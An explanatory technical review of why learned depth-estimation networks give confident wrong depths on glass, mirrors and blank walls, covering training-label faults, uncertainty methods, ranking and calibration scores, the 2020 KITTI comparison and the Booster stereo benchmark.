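# Confident errors in learned depth estimation on glass, mirrors and textureless surfaces

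## How networks estimate depth and state their uncertainty

Depth estimation means working out how far the camera is from whatever each pixel of an image shows. The result is a depth map, an image that holds distances instead of colours. Mobile robots and drones use depth maps to find free space, and robot arms use them to place a gripper. Neural networks can now produce depth maps from ordinary camera images, and they do so well on most scenes. But on glass, mirrors and blank surfaces, they often predict a smooth, believable surface in the wrong place. For example, a network may show an open corridor where a glass door stands.

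Many depth networks also output an uncertainty for each pixel so that downstream software can discard bad values. How often the depth is wrong is therefore a separate question from how often high uncertainty flags the error. A robot, for example, has no reason to slow down for a wrong depth value unless the uncertainty is high.

### Depth from one image, from two, and without labels

A monocular network estimates depth from a single image, which does not contain enough information to determine it. A doll's house close up and a real house further off can give the same picture, which is why Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, call the problem ill-posed. The network fills the gap with regularities from its training data, such as perspective, shading, which objects hide which, and how large things usually are. Some networks output metric depth,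 in metres. Others output relative depth, which is correct only up to an unknown scale a and sometimes an unknown shift b, so if D is a correct answer, aD + b is too. To use relative depth, a robot has to find a and b from another measurement.

The largest monocular networks, known as depth foundation models, work on new scenes without retraining. Depth Anything V2 is a well-known example. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich, 2025) describes how it is trained. A large teacher network learns from synthetic images, for which the renderer supplies exact depth, and then labels many real photographs for further training.

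A stereo network takes two images from cameras a known distance apart. A nearby point shifts a lot between the two images and a distant point shifts little. The network looks for the match of each left-hand pixel in the right-hand image, and the shift gives the depth:

Z = fB/d

Here Z is the depth in metres, f the focal length in pixels, B the baseline (the distance between the cameras) in metres, and d the disparity (the shift in pixels). With f = 700 pixels and B = 0.12 m, a disparity of 42 pixels means a depth of 2 m, and 14 pixels means 6 m. A matching error of one pixel changes the 2 m depth by about 5 cm and the 6 m depth by more than 40 cm. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this effect as depth resolution worsening with the square of distance. The geometry is exact, but the calculated depth is reliable only if the network has found the right match.

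Self-supervised networks differ in how they learn. In use, most of them take a single image, like any other monocular network. In training they see two views of a scene, from a stereo pair or from successive video frames, and no measured distances. The network predicts a depth D for each pixel p of the target view. The training program then computes where that pixel should appear in the other view,

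p′ = K T D(p) K⁻¹ p,

where K is the camera's calibration matrix and T the camera's motion between the views. It copies the colour it finds at p′, and in this way rebuilds the target image from the other one. The difference between the rebuilt image and the real one is the photometric loss, and training adjusts the depth to reduce it. Marsal, Chabot and colleagues (2023), in *MonoProb*, a self-supervised method that also predicts an uncertainty, set out what this takes for granted: objects keep the same brightness in both views, and no surface has a uniform texture. Glass and mirrors break the first assumption and a white wall breaks the second.

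### What reaches the camera from a pane, a mirror and a blank wall

When a camera points at a clean window pane, it mostly sees the scene behind the pane or a reflection in it, as Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe in *GlassGuard*, a system for mapping glass. In a mirror, it sees only a reflection. If the mirror is 2 m away and a chair stands 3 m in front of it, light from the chair travels 5 m by way of the mirror, and the chair appears to stand 3 m behind the glass. With a blank wall, the camera does see the surface itself, but every patch looks like its neighbours, so a stereo program has nothing to match. In *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a classical block-matching program leaves holes in the depth map where it has no confident match, whereas a depth network normally returns a value for every pixel, including those where block matching would leave a hole.

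In stereo, a pixel on glass can have two geometrically valid disparities, one for the glass and one for what is behind it. With the cameras above, a pane at 2 m should shift by 42 pixels between the two images, and a wall seen through it at 6 m by 14. *Eye2Eye* (2025), a paper on generating stereo video, makes the same point about shiny surfaces, where a pixel has one disparity for the surface and another for the reflected object. Usually only the object behind the glass or in the reflection has any detail to match. According to *A Survey on Deep Stereo Matching in the Twenties* (2024), a matching algorithm matches the points behind a transparent object.

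The depth of a glass pane is ambiguous unless one specifies which surface is meant. *Seeing and Seeing Through the Glass* (2025) counts a new layer at every change of medium along the camera ray, from air into glass, from glass into air, and so on to the wall. *SeeGroup* (2026) also estimates several layers, and notes that most work targets only the first. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (Karim, Samin and colleagues, 2026) gives that target a physical definition. The first physical surface is the nearest surface along a camera ray that would stop a solid object, which is the pane for a window and the mirror glass for a mirror. This definition is the one that matters for avoiding collisions, because a drone will hit a pane 2 m away whatever lies behind it.

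Karim and colleagues also show that a single image may not be enough to determine depth. A corridor seen through an open doorway, in a mirror, on a screen or through a window can produce exactly the same picture, even though the distance to the first physical surface differs. If the pictures are identical, no network can distinguish these cases from one view, however well it is trained. In practice, a frame, a smudge or a faint reflection often helps distinguish them.

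### Why the training labels fail in the same places

Supervised networks learn from measured distances, and for real scenes these mostly come from depth sensors. Glass and mirrors defeat the sensors too.

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. Li, Zhao and Schwertfeger (2024), in *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans*, describe how a pane of glass splits a pulse three ways. Some of the light returns directly from the glass and gives the true distance to it, but this echo is strong only when the beam hits the glass nearly head on. Some passes through and returns from an object behind. The rest reflects off the glass, hits an object on the scanner's side and returns by the same route, so the scanner places that object beyond the glass. One of their scanners keeps at most two echoes per pulse, the strongest and the last. In their worked example, the glass's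 echo is neither, so the scanner discards it. In one of their maps, of an area with windows and mirrors, nearly 700,000 of the 6.3 million points are reflections.

Time-of-flight cameras also time the light, over a whole image at once, and have the same problem. *When Depth Lies* (2026) explains that, at a mirror, depth sensors report the distance light travels by way of the mirror. Structured-light sensors instead project a pattern and compute depth from how it shifts. They need a surface that scatters the pattern back to the camera, and clear glass and mirrors scatter very little.

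When a sensor gets no usable signal, it leaves a gap in the depth labels, which training usually skips. *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), for example, computes its loss only where the label is valid, so the network learns nothing about mirrors from the gaps they leave. False readings do more harm because the network learns to reproduce them. *OptiGeo* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that raw sensor labels can give a glass surface the depth of the background and still look valid. Such labels often survive the usual cleaning.

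In *Is my Depth Ground-Truth Good Enough?*, Jung, Ruhkamp and colleagues (2022) measured the effect. They filmed household objects with several depth sensors at once and built reference depth from 3D scans, coating the difficult objects with a vanishing spray before scanning. They then trained the same monocular network separately on each sensor's labels and on the scans. On transparent objects, the networks trained on time-of-flight labels had a root-mean-square error of about 208 mm, compared with 45 mm for the network trained on the scans. When scored against their own sensors instead, the time-of-flight networks seemed to have errors of only 56 mm for one sensor and 90 mm for the other. A benchmark that takes its reference depth from the same sensor as the training labels will therefore miss much of the problem. The study is small, with three test scenes and a modest network, and synthetic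 labels like those used for Depth Anything V2 avoid this fault. But the gap between 56 and 208 mm is large enough that it is always worth checking where a benchmark's "true" depth on glass came from.

### How a network states its uncertainty

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more training would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model, and it should be high on scenes unlike the training set. The methods below differ in which kind they are meant to capture.

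In the predicted-variance method, the network outputs a depth μ and a standard deviation σ for each pixel. Training minimises (y − μ)²/(2σ²) + log σ, where y is the label. A larger σ shrinks the first term and raises the second, and for a given error the loss is lowest when σ equals the size of that error. σ is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) shows example images with higher aleatoric uncertainty on reflective surfaces. But σ follows the error against the label, so if the label on a glass pane is the depth of the wall behind it, a network that outputs that depth has a small error and learns a small σ.

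An ensemble consists of several separately trained networks that estimate the depth of the same image. The mean of their estimates serves as the predicted depth, and the spread serves as the epistemic uncertainty. The computation required grows with the number of networks, and an error they all share does not increase the spread.

**Monte Carlo dropout** runs the same image through a network several times, switching off a different random set of its parts each time, and takes the spread of the depth estimates as the uncertainty. Ordinary dropout switches parts off only during training, to guard against overfitting. The method needs only one trained network, but several passes per image.

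**Evidential regression.** *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) estimates both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in a single pass. The network outputs four numbers per pixel, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a distribution over possible means and variances. The depth is γ, the aleatoric variance is β/(α − 1), and the epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, which acts as a count of the evidence. These formulas may not correctly separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (2022) redefines both quantities, and on indoor depth images the original epistemic estimate is nearly equal to the redefined aleatoric one.

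**Native confidence.** Some recent networks rebuild a scene in 3D from a set of images and output a confidence C for each pixel along with the geometry. C was introduced as a weight on the pixel's error in the training loss. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) derives how to interpret it as an uncertainty. The loss for a pixel with error e is Ce − α log C, where α is a fixed constant (unrelated to the α above). This is lowest when C = α/e, so α/C can be read as the expected error. This interpretation is exact only for a fully trained network used with the same kind of target, prediction scaling and data as in training.

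### Ranking and calibration

Uncertainty estimates can be useful in two ways. They can rank the pixels correctly, with the highest uncertainty on the worst depths, and they can be calibrated, so that a stated uncertainty of 10 cm goes with errors of about 10 cm.

The usual test of how well uncertainty ranks pixels by error is a sparsification curve, which plots the mean error of the remaining pixels as the most uncertain are removed one by one. If the ranking is good, the curve falls steadily. Removing pixels in order of their true error, largest first, gives the best possible curve, called the oracle. *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (2018) introduced the area between the two curves as a summary score, called the area under the sparsification error (AUSE), which is zero for a perfect ranking. The version in *Neuromorphic Monocular Depth Estimation with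 Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) also divides this area by the mean error of the whole set.

This example uses ten pixels, one of which (F) is on a mirror. The last two columns give the mean error of the pixels that remain just before each removal, all in metres.

| Pixel | Stated uncertainty | Actual error | Mean error left, by uncertainty | Mean error left, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
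| B | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| F (mirror) | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| G | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| H | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| I | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| J | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Dividing the average gap between the curves by the overall mean error of 0.55 m gives an AUSE of about 0.045. Removing pixels at random would give an AUSE of about 0.41 on average. By this measure the ranking is very good, although it places the pixel with the largest error in the middle.

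The calibration is poor, since most errors are nearly twice the stated uncertainty. AUSE cannot show this because it depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so multiplying them all by ten leaves the score unchanged. *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels* (Kim and Huang, 2026) therefore divides the actual error by the stated uncertainty, which should give 1. On the driving dataset KITTI, the result is 1.94 for MonoProb and more than 3 for the nearest objects, which a vehicle would reach first.

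Coverage, a related check, is the share of pixels whose true depth falls inside the interval that the uncertainty implies. A 90% interval should contain the true depth for 90% of pixels. If every uncertainty in the table is doubled, an interval of one σ either side contains the true depth for nine pixels out of ten, with the mirror as the exception.

A small mirror is even easier to overlook in a full-sized image. Suppose it covers 1% of the pixels and its depth is wrong by 1 m, while errors elsewhere are spread evenly between 0 and 10 cm and the uncertainty ranks them perfectly. If the mirror pixels get an uncertainty in the middle of the range, AUSE is about 0.11, against 0.57 for a random order. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error, which Deng and colleagues use as their ranking score, is 0.985 out of a possible 1. Even if the mirror gets the lowest uncertainty in the image,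 the correlation is still about 0.94, although AUSE, which accounts for error size, is then worse than random. Testing whether a method flags mirrors therefore requires scoring the mirror pixels separately.

A depth value is *confidently wrong* when it is far from the first physical surface and its stated uncertainty is low enough for a user to accept it. Both thresholds depend on the user. Suppose a robot can tolerate errors of up to 0.5 m and accepts any pixel in the table with an uncertainty of 0.30 m or less. Five of the ten depths are wrong, but the robot rejects four of them, so only the mirror pixel is confidently wrong. If the stated uncertainties had been half as large, the AUSE would have been the same, but the robot would have accepted all ten pixels and all five wrong depths would have been confidently wrong. If the uncertainties had been twice as large, the robot would have rejected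 the mirror pixel, but also E and G, whose depths were good enough to use.

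## Self-supervised networks: the 2020 KITTI comparison of uncertainty methods

Self-supervised networks learn depth by rebuilding one camera view from another, so training does not correct a wrong depth that still rebuilds the view well. This happens on blank walls and reflective surfaces. The uncertainty estimate can also be wrong there, because some uncertainty methods learn from the same comparison between the rebuilt and real views. The first broad comparison of uncertainty methods for these networks, on the driving dataset KITTI, dates from 2020.

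### The photometric loss

Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018), in *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, introduced Monodepth2, a network whose loss much later work has kept. Once the training program has rebuilt the target image I from a neighbouring view, it compares I with the rebuilt image Ĩ and computes a photometric error for each pixel:

pe = 0.85 × (1 − SSIM(I, Ĩ))/2 + 0.15 × |I − Ĩ|

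SSIM (structural similarity) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of the small patches around the pixel, and equals 1 when the patches are identical. The second term is the plain difference in colour. With several neighbouring views, the program keeps the smallest error for each pixel, since an object visible in one view may be hidden in another.

Stereo training uses the known offset between the two cameras as the motion between the views. Video training needs a second network to estimate that motion, and the resulting depth has an unknown scale.

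The full loss adds two things:

L = μ × pe + λ × L_s, with L_s = |∂ₓd| e^(−|∂ₓI|) + |∂ᵧd| e^(−|∂ᵧI|)

Here d is the inverse depth divided by its average over the image. L_s penalises changes in d between neighbouring pixels, but penalises them less where the image also changes, since an edge in the image is often an edge in depth. The weight λ on L_s is only 0.001. The mask μ is 1 if the rebuilt image matches the target better than the unaltered neighbouring frame does, and 0 otherwise. Godard and colleagues added it mainly to exclude frames from a stationary camera and cars that move at the camera's speed. *SAP-Depth* (2026) still trains on a photometric loss and a smoothness loss of this kind.

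### Blank walls and reflections

Godard and colleagues note that a very large number of wrong depths can rebuild a view correctly. Most of them fail on a textured surface because the colours stop matching, but not on a blank wall. Take the stereo cameras from the earlier example (f = 700 pixels, B = 0.12 m) and a white wall 2 m away, where the correct disparity is 42 pixels. If the wall is equally white for 30 pixels on either side of the correct match, any disparity from 12 to 72 pixels finds the same white, so every depth from 1.2 m to 7 m gives a photometric error of almost zero. *UM-Depth* (Um, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how this low error can mislead the network into treating a wrong depth as correct, which training then reinforces.

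The photometric error does not favour any of these depths, so the small smoothness term determines the predicted depth. It spreads the depth at the wall's edges, such as a door frame or a skirting board, across the blank area. The result may be close to the truth if the edge depths are right, but otherwise it is a smooth surface in the wrong place. Even correct edge depths do not determine the shape between them. Along a row of uniform pixels, the penalty is the same for any profile that goes from one edge's value to the other's without reversing direction, so a sudden step gets the same penalty as a flat wall seen at an angle.

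The mask μ often removes blank areas from the photometric loss, since a white pixel looks the same whether or not the program has shifted the image. This stops the photometric error from reinforcing a wrong depth in those areas, but the network still outputs a depth for them and has even less evidence to learn it from.

On a reflective surface, by contrast, the loss has a clear minimum at the wrong depth. Shi, Dikov and colleagues (2023), in *3D Distillation*, explain this with a lamp reflected in a shiny surface. The loss is lowest at the depth of the lamp's mirror image, which lies beyond the surface, so the network learns to overestimate the depth of the highlight. In the earlier example, the mirror 2 m away has a disparity of 42 pixels, and the reflected chair, which appears at 5 m, has a disparity of about 17. If the network outputs the correct 2 m, the program uses a shift of 42 pixels,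 compares the chair with a different part of the reflected room and computes a high error. If the network outputs 5 m, the program compares the chair with itself and the error is close to zero. Training therefore moves the predicted depth away from the first physical surface. A clean window has the same effect, with the scene behind it in place of the reflection.

Godard and colleagues acknowledge that their model, like all methods based on image reconstruction, fails on objects that violate the loss's assumptions about appearance. Their failure cases include poor depth on reflective regions.

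### Eleven methods, three kinds of training

In *On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation*, Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues (2020) added eleven uncertainty methods to Monodepth2. They trained each version on video, on stereo pairs and on both together. The comparison used KITTI, which has about 42,000 stereo frames from 61 driving scenes.

Poggi and colleagues scored the uncertainty by AUSE for three error measures, and the table gives the values for root-mean-square error. These values are in metres because, unlike the AUSE in the earlier worked example, they are not divided by the average error. Lower is better, and an asterisk marks a method that ranked pixels worse than a random order would. The table leaves out the two combinations that use a snapshot ensemble, which scored close to the other combinations.

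| Method | Where the uncertainty comes from | Video | Stereo | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip difference | Depth of the image compared with depth of its left-right flip | 2.86 | 2.52 | 2.50 |
| Dropout | Spread of 8 passes through one network | 2.57 | 6.16* | 7.11* |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | Spread of 8 networks, each trained on a random quarter of the data | 3.98* | 2.29 | 2.27 |
| Snapshot ensemble | Spread of 8 versions saved during one training run | 3.98* | 2.25 | 2.25 |
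| Learned reprojection | Extra output trained to predict the photometric error | 2.97 | 2.28 | 2.66 |
| Predicted variance | Extra output that divides the photometric error in the loss | 2.56 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| Self-teaching | Second network that learns the first one's depth, with a variance | 2.01 | 1.68 | 1.65 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble with predicted variance | Both sources added | 2.45 | 0.81 | 1.96 |
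| Bootstrapped ensemble with self-teaching | Both sources added | 1.92 | 1.65 | 1.69 |

The best method depends on the training data. For networks trained on video, self-teaching is the best single method, and combining it with an ensemble improves the results slightly. For those trained on stereo pairs, predicted variance performs far better than the other methods. For those trained on both, self-teaching alone has the lowest score.

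Poggi and colleagues attribute this to the camera's motion. In video training, the photometric error can be high because the estimated motion is wrong, even if the depth is right, so a variance learned from that error reflects errors in both motion and depth. In self-teaching, the second network learns directly from the first one's depth maps, so its training doesn't use the estimated motion. They also suspect that the two ensembles do badly with video because the scale of the depth is unknown in training.

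Much of predicted variance's lead in stereo comes from the choice of error measure. It ties with self-teaching at 0.022 when the error is relative to the true distance. Root-mean-square error gives more weight to distant pixels, where errors in metres are largest, but a robot avoiding a collision depends on the near ones.

Some methods also change the predicted depth. Dropout roughly doubled the average relative error in combined training, from 8.4% to 17.2%, while self-teaching slightly improved the depth in all three training setups. For the networks trained only on video, Poggi and colleagues used the true depth to rescale the predictions before scoring them, which a robot cannot do.

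### What these uncertainties measure on a mirror

The loss for predicted variance is pe/u + log u, where pe is the photometric error (a difference in colour) and u is the predicted uncertainty. Setting its derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = pe, so the network learns to predict its photometric error. This is a good guide to the depth error only where the two errors rise and fall together. The low AUSE in stereo training suggests that they do over most of a street scene. On the mirror, a depth of 5 m has a photometric error close to zero, so an ideally trained network would predict almost no uncertainty for a depth that is 3 m wrong. On the white wall, any depth from 1.2 m to 7 m would get the same low uncertainty.

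Learned reprojection has the same weakness, since its extra output copies the photometric error directly, and that error can be low on blank walls and mirrors even when the depth is wrong. Poggi and colleagues expected the method to detect ambiguities such as low texture because the error should be high where the depth is wrong.

In self-teaching, the variance depends on the difference between the two networks' depth estimates. If the first network consistently gives a mirror the depth of the reflected room, the second can learn to reproduce that depth with little error and a small variance. Ensembles and dropout compute uncertainty without using the photometric error, but they report high uncertainty only where their depth estimates differ.

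This reasoning applies to ideal cases. A polished table shows its grain as well as the lamp's reflection, and a highlight changes shape and brightness as the camera moves. Some photometric error therefore usually remains, and the uncertainty may rise with it, but only measurements on such surfaces can show by how much.

### What the KITTI labels cover

The 2020 comparison does not provide that measurement, largely because of how KITTI's true depth was made. It comes from a 64-layer laser scanner, and *Confidence Propagation through CNNs for Guided Sparse Depth Regression* (2018) reports that 5% of image pixels have a laser depth. Poggi and colleagues used the improved labels from *Sparsity Invariant CNNs* (2017), which exist for 652 of the 697 test images. *Confidence Propagation* explains that these labels leave out pixels where the laser disagrees with the depth computed from the two cameras.

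This filter removes many faulty laser readings, but it affects surfaces differently:

- **Windows.** The laser may pass through a car window and measure a seat, while stereo matching finds a reflected building. The two disagree, so the pixel gets no label. If both find the seat, the label survives with the seat's depth, and a network that misses the window scores as correct. The pane itself has a correct label only where both methods detect it, for example on dirt or a sticker.
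- **Car bodies.** Number plates, edges and dull paint can keep their labels. On a shiny door, stereo matching may follow the reflection of the street, and the filter then discards the laser's value even if it is right.
- **Blank areas.** A laser usually measures a plain wall well, but the label survives only if stereo matching also gets the depth right, which is hard without texture. The sky returns no laser light and has no labels.

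All of these surfaces except the sky can therefore have some pixels with valid labels. But the filter tends to remove the pixels where image matching fails. Self-supervised networks learn from image matching, so they are also most likely to be wrong at those pixels.

Poggi and colleagues repeated their tests with the unfiltered laser data. The average relative error of the video-trained Monodepth2 rose from 9.0% to 11.5%, and self-teaching and predicted variance ranked in the same order as before for each kind of training. The unfiltered data also contain more errors, so the rise does not measure how badly the network does on the missing surfaces.

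The study reports only whole-image scores, not scores for each surface. It is good evidence of which method ranks errors best on the labelled parts of street scenes, but it cannot show whether any method flags errors on windows.

### Better rankings since 2020

Hornauer, El-Ghoussani and Belagiannis (2025), in *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation*, developed a method that needs no extra training. It estimates depth for an image and for its left-right flip, flips the second depth map back, and takes the squared difference at each pixel. It then computes how sensitive that difference is to small changes in the network's internal features. The method reports high uncertainty where this sensitivity is high.

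On KITTI, the gradient method has an AUSE (lower is better) of 0.53 m for the video-trained Monodepth2, compared with 2.01 m for self-teaching. With stereo training, the gradient method scores 0.51 m and predicted variance 0.95 m. The gradient method takes about 19 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for predicted variance and 47 for an ensemble of eight. It does worse than predicted variance on the indoor dataset NYU Depth V2, scoring 0.25 m against 0.16 m with a network trained on measured depth.

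The ranking is much better on KITTI, but setting a threshold for a robot would be hard because the method rescales each uncertainty map to run from 0 to 1. Every map therefore has a pixel at 0 and another at 1, even if the network has misjudged the whole view or got all of it right. The paper's calibration score does not test for this, because it rescales the actual errors to the same range. Hornauer and colleagues argue that highlighting the regions with large errors is enough, whatever the unit. That may be enough for comparing methods, but flying a drone safely requires an estimate of whether an obstacle could be a metre closer than predicted.

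Flipping the image may also be a weak test for glass. A flipped photograph of a mirror still shows a believable room, so a network that predicts depth for the reflected room in one version will probably do the same in the other. Hornauer and colleagues did not score reflective or blank regions separately. Their KITTI labels are the filtered ones, and their indoor labels come from a Kinect, whose structured-light sensor often gets no reading from glass.

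### Attempts to correct the depth

More recent work has mostly used uncertainty to improve the depth, and has evaluated only the depth. UM-Depth is aimed partly at textureless regions. Its network predicts a variance σ² for each pixel, then refines the depth of the 20% of pixels with the highest variance. This lowers the average relative error on KITTI from 9.1% to 8.9%, and the root-mean-square error from 4.23 m to 4.15 m.

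But the variance comes from the loss pe²/σ² + log σ², which is lowest when σ² = pe². Um and colleagues warn that pe can be low on a plain wall even when the depth is wrong, so the mask may miss the pixels that most need refining. They don't score the uncertainty or report depth errors for blank regions alone, so this remains untested in their paper. They say large errors occur in the sky, but KITTI has no labels there.

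Another approach trains the single-image network on depth from a stereo network instead of on the photometric loss. *Adaptive confidence thresholding for monocular depth estimation* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2020) assigns a confidence to each stereo depth and gives less weight to those with low confidence. However, the stereo network is also self-supervised, so it too can learn the depth of a reflection. The confidence estimate can be trained on laser measurements or, without them, on signals such as the reprojection error. In the second case, the depth of the reflection may also receive high confidence.

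For reflective surfaces, 3D Distillation provides the most direct evidence. Shi and colleagues start from the fact that a highlight on a table moves as the camera moves, so some frames show the same spot without it. Their method has four steps:

1. Train three different networks on indoor video with the photometric loss, using known camera positions.
2. Merge the depth maps from many frames into one 3D model of the room, in which the clean views outweigh the bad ones.
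3. Compare the three networks at each pixel. Where the standard deviation of their depths is at least 0.4 m, take the depth from the 3D model as the training label. Elsewhere keep the network's own depth, which has finer detail.
4. Train a new network on these labels.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on ScanNet, a large dataset of indoor scenes, and selected 439 validation images with visible reflections or glossy surfaces and 1,012 without. The table gives the average relative error on each set. Self-teaching here means training a second network on the depth predicted by the first, without a predicted variance.

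| Network and training | With reflections | Without reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2, photometric loss | 20.6% | 16.9% |
| Monodepth2, self-teaching | 19.2% | 16.1% |
| Monodepth2, 3D Distillation | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| MonoViT, photometric loss | 17.9% | 14.0% |
| MonoViT, self-teaching | 17.6% | 13.4% |
| MonoViT, 3D Distillation | 12.6% | 13.3% |

MonoViT is newer and more accurate than Monodepth2, but when both are trained with the photometric loss, MonoViT's accuracy drops slightly more on the reflective images. This is expected if the loss causes the errors. Self-teaching barely helps MonoViT on these images because the student network also learns its teacher's mistakes. 3D Distillation removes most of the drop for both networks.

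The third step comes closest to testing uncertainty on reflections. Shi and colleagues also tried two other ways of choosing where to use the 3D model. On the reflective images, the error was 15.6% using disagreement between networks, 16.3% using a check for consistent depth across three views, and 17.2% using a direct comparison of the network's depth with the model. The three networks must therefore disagree on a useful share of the highlights. Unlike the ensembles in the 2020 comparison, they have different architectures, and Shi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in how the networks capture fine detail.

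This evidence is indirect, because the paper reports neither AUSE nor the number of highlights on which all three networks agreed on a wrong depth. The final network outputs no uncertainty estimate, so a robot using it would get better depth but no warning of remaining errors. The method also does not handle mirrors. A mirror shows a reflection from every angle, so there may be no clean views to correct the bad ones.

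*Intrinsic Image Decomposition for Robust Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation on Reflective Surfaces* (2025) also finds reflective regions from changes between views, without labels, and reports more accurate depth on three indoor datasets. *GIFT* (2026) fine-tunes existing single-image networks on groups of images that show the same geometry with different surface appearances. If the predicted depths within a group differ, at least one of them must be wrong. The size of the difference also gives a way to score the network without measured depth. But this score cannot detect an error that stays the same across the group, and a robot looking at a real window has no second version of the scene with a different surface.

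Both papers report improvements in depth, not in uncertainty. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a score for a self-supervised network's uncertainty on reflective or blank regions alone. The reflective ScanNet images would be a convenient starting point, but Shi and colleagues selected whole images, so someone would first have to outline the reflective pixels. They would also have to check ScanNet's ground-truth depth, because it comes from a depth camera, which can fail on shiny surfaces.

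## Stereo networks: the Booster benchmark

The self-supervised networks in the last section use a second view only in training. A stereo network has two views every time it runs, so it can usually triangulate depth instead of inferring it from how the scene looks. On a mirror, however, it may accurately measure the depth of the reflection instead of the mirror's surface. Scoring these errors requires the surface's true depth, which KITTI's labels rarely include for reflective surfaces. Booster, a set of indoor stereo images, includes it.

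### Matching costs on a mirror, a pane and a blank wall

A stereo program finds the disparity of a pixel in the left image by comparing the small patch around it with patches along the same row of the right image. Each comparison gives a matching cost, which is low when the two patches look alike. Plotting the cost against the disparity gives a curve for that pixel, and a simple program picks the disparity with the lowest cost.

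In the earlier mirror example, the glass is 2 m away and should have a disparity of 42 pixels. The reflected chair appears 5 m away and has a disparity of 16.8 pixels. The chair has edges and colours to match but the clean glass has none, so the curve has one sharp minimum near 17 pixels and none at 42, and the program outputs a depth of 5 m.

If a slightly dirty pane is 2 m from the camera and the wall behind it is 6 m from the camera, the matching error has two minima, one at a disparity of 42 pixels for the dirt and one at 14 for the wall. The minimum at 42 gets shallower as the glass gets cleaner, and on a spotless pane only the one at 14 remains.

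The curve is flat for the blank wall from the earlier example, which is also 2 m away. All disparities from 12 to 72 pixels have nearly the same matching cost, so camera noise determines which is lowest.

Classical stereo programs use these costs to decide whether to accept a match. In *Integrating Disparity Confidence Estimation into Relative Depth Prior-Guided Unsupervised Stereo Matching*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) list several cost-based confidence measures, including the peak ratio, defined here as the second-lowest minimum of the curve divided by the lowest. A ratio near 1 means that another disparity fits almost as well. The left-right check instead searches in the opposite direction, from the matched pixel in the right image back to the left image. If the two disparities differ by more than a pixel or two, the program rejects the match.

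The table applies both measures to the example. The costs are invented, on a scale where 0 means identical patches.

| Surface at 2 m | Lowest minimum | Next minimum | Peak ratio | Left-right check | Depth output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 2 | 30 | 15 | Passes | 5 m |
| Spotless pane | 2 | 30 | 15 | Passes | 6 m |
| Slightly dirty pane | 8 | 10 | 1.25 | Usually passes | 6 m |
| Blank wall | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Fails for many pixels | Anything from 1.2 to 7 m |

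The peak ratio indicates low confidence for the wall and the dirty pane but high confidence for the mirror. The mirror also passes the left-right check because the reflected chair appears in both images just as a real chair 5 m away would.

If the matching costs on the wall are pure noise, about half the pixels will still pass the left-right check, because both searches use the same costs and often pick the same match. Neighbouring pixels that pass will have very different depths, so disparity agreement, another measure that Liu and colleagues list, gives them low confidence. But it would also pass the mirror, since the reflected chair is a smooth object.

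### When a network fills in the wall

A stereo network uses more than matching scores to estimate disparity. RAFT-Stereo, a widely used network, refines its disparity map over 20 or 32 steps. At each step it combines the matching scores around its current estimate with features of the left image. These features let it apply patterns learned from its training data, for example that a white area between two door frames is usually a flat wall.

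This often gives the right depth for a blank wall, but it makes the left-right check much less useful. The network will probably fill in the same smooth wall in both directions, so the two maps agree even if the wall is in the wrong place. The peak ratio of the raw matching costs still flags the wall, including where the network has filled it in correctly, so a robot that rejects all the flagged pixels also discards correct depths.

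The image features can also help on a mirror, where the frame and surrounding wall suggest a flat surface. To use these clues, the network has to learn to weight them more heavily than a very good match, so it needs training labels that give the depth of the mirror itself.

### True depth for glass and mirrors

Zama Ramirez, Costanzino and colleagues (2023), in *Booster*, obtained such labels by painting the scenes. They set up two 12-megapixel cameras about 8 cm apart in 85 indoor scenes and first took ordinary stereo images of each scene under different lighting. They then covered every transparent or reflective surface with paint or spray, and took about a hundred more images while six projectors projected random coloured patterns over the scene. The paint made each mirror opaque and the patterns gave it detail, so a stereo program could match the mirror's own surface.

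Zama Ramirez and colleagues ran RAFT-Stereo on the patterned images, averaging the matching scores over all the patterns. They then sharpened the disparity map and removed the remaining errors by hand. The networks under test receive only the ordinary images taken before the painting. The labels cover only the nearest surface.

On 153 flat regions, the labels differ from a fitted plane by 0.053 pixels on average. This check would not detect labels that place a whole surface at the wrong distance, but Zama Ramirez and colleagues also measured some of the scenes with a lidar camera, and about 82% of those measurements agree with the labels to within 1 cm. The labels were made with RAFT-Stereo, which could bias the benchmark in its favour, but another network, CREStereo, does better.

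Booster has 606 labelled image pairs, but many show the same scene under different lighting. The stereo test set has 191 pairs from only 26 scenes, so a few mirrors and panes can strongly affect the scores.

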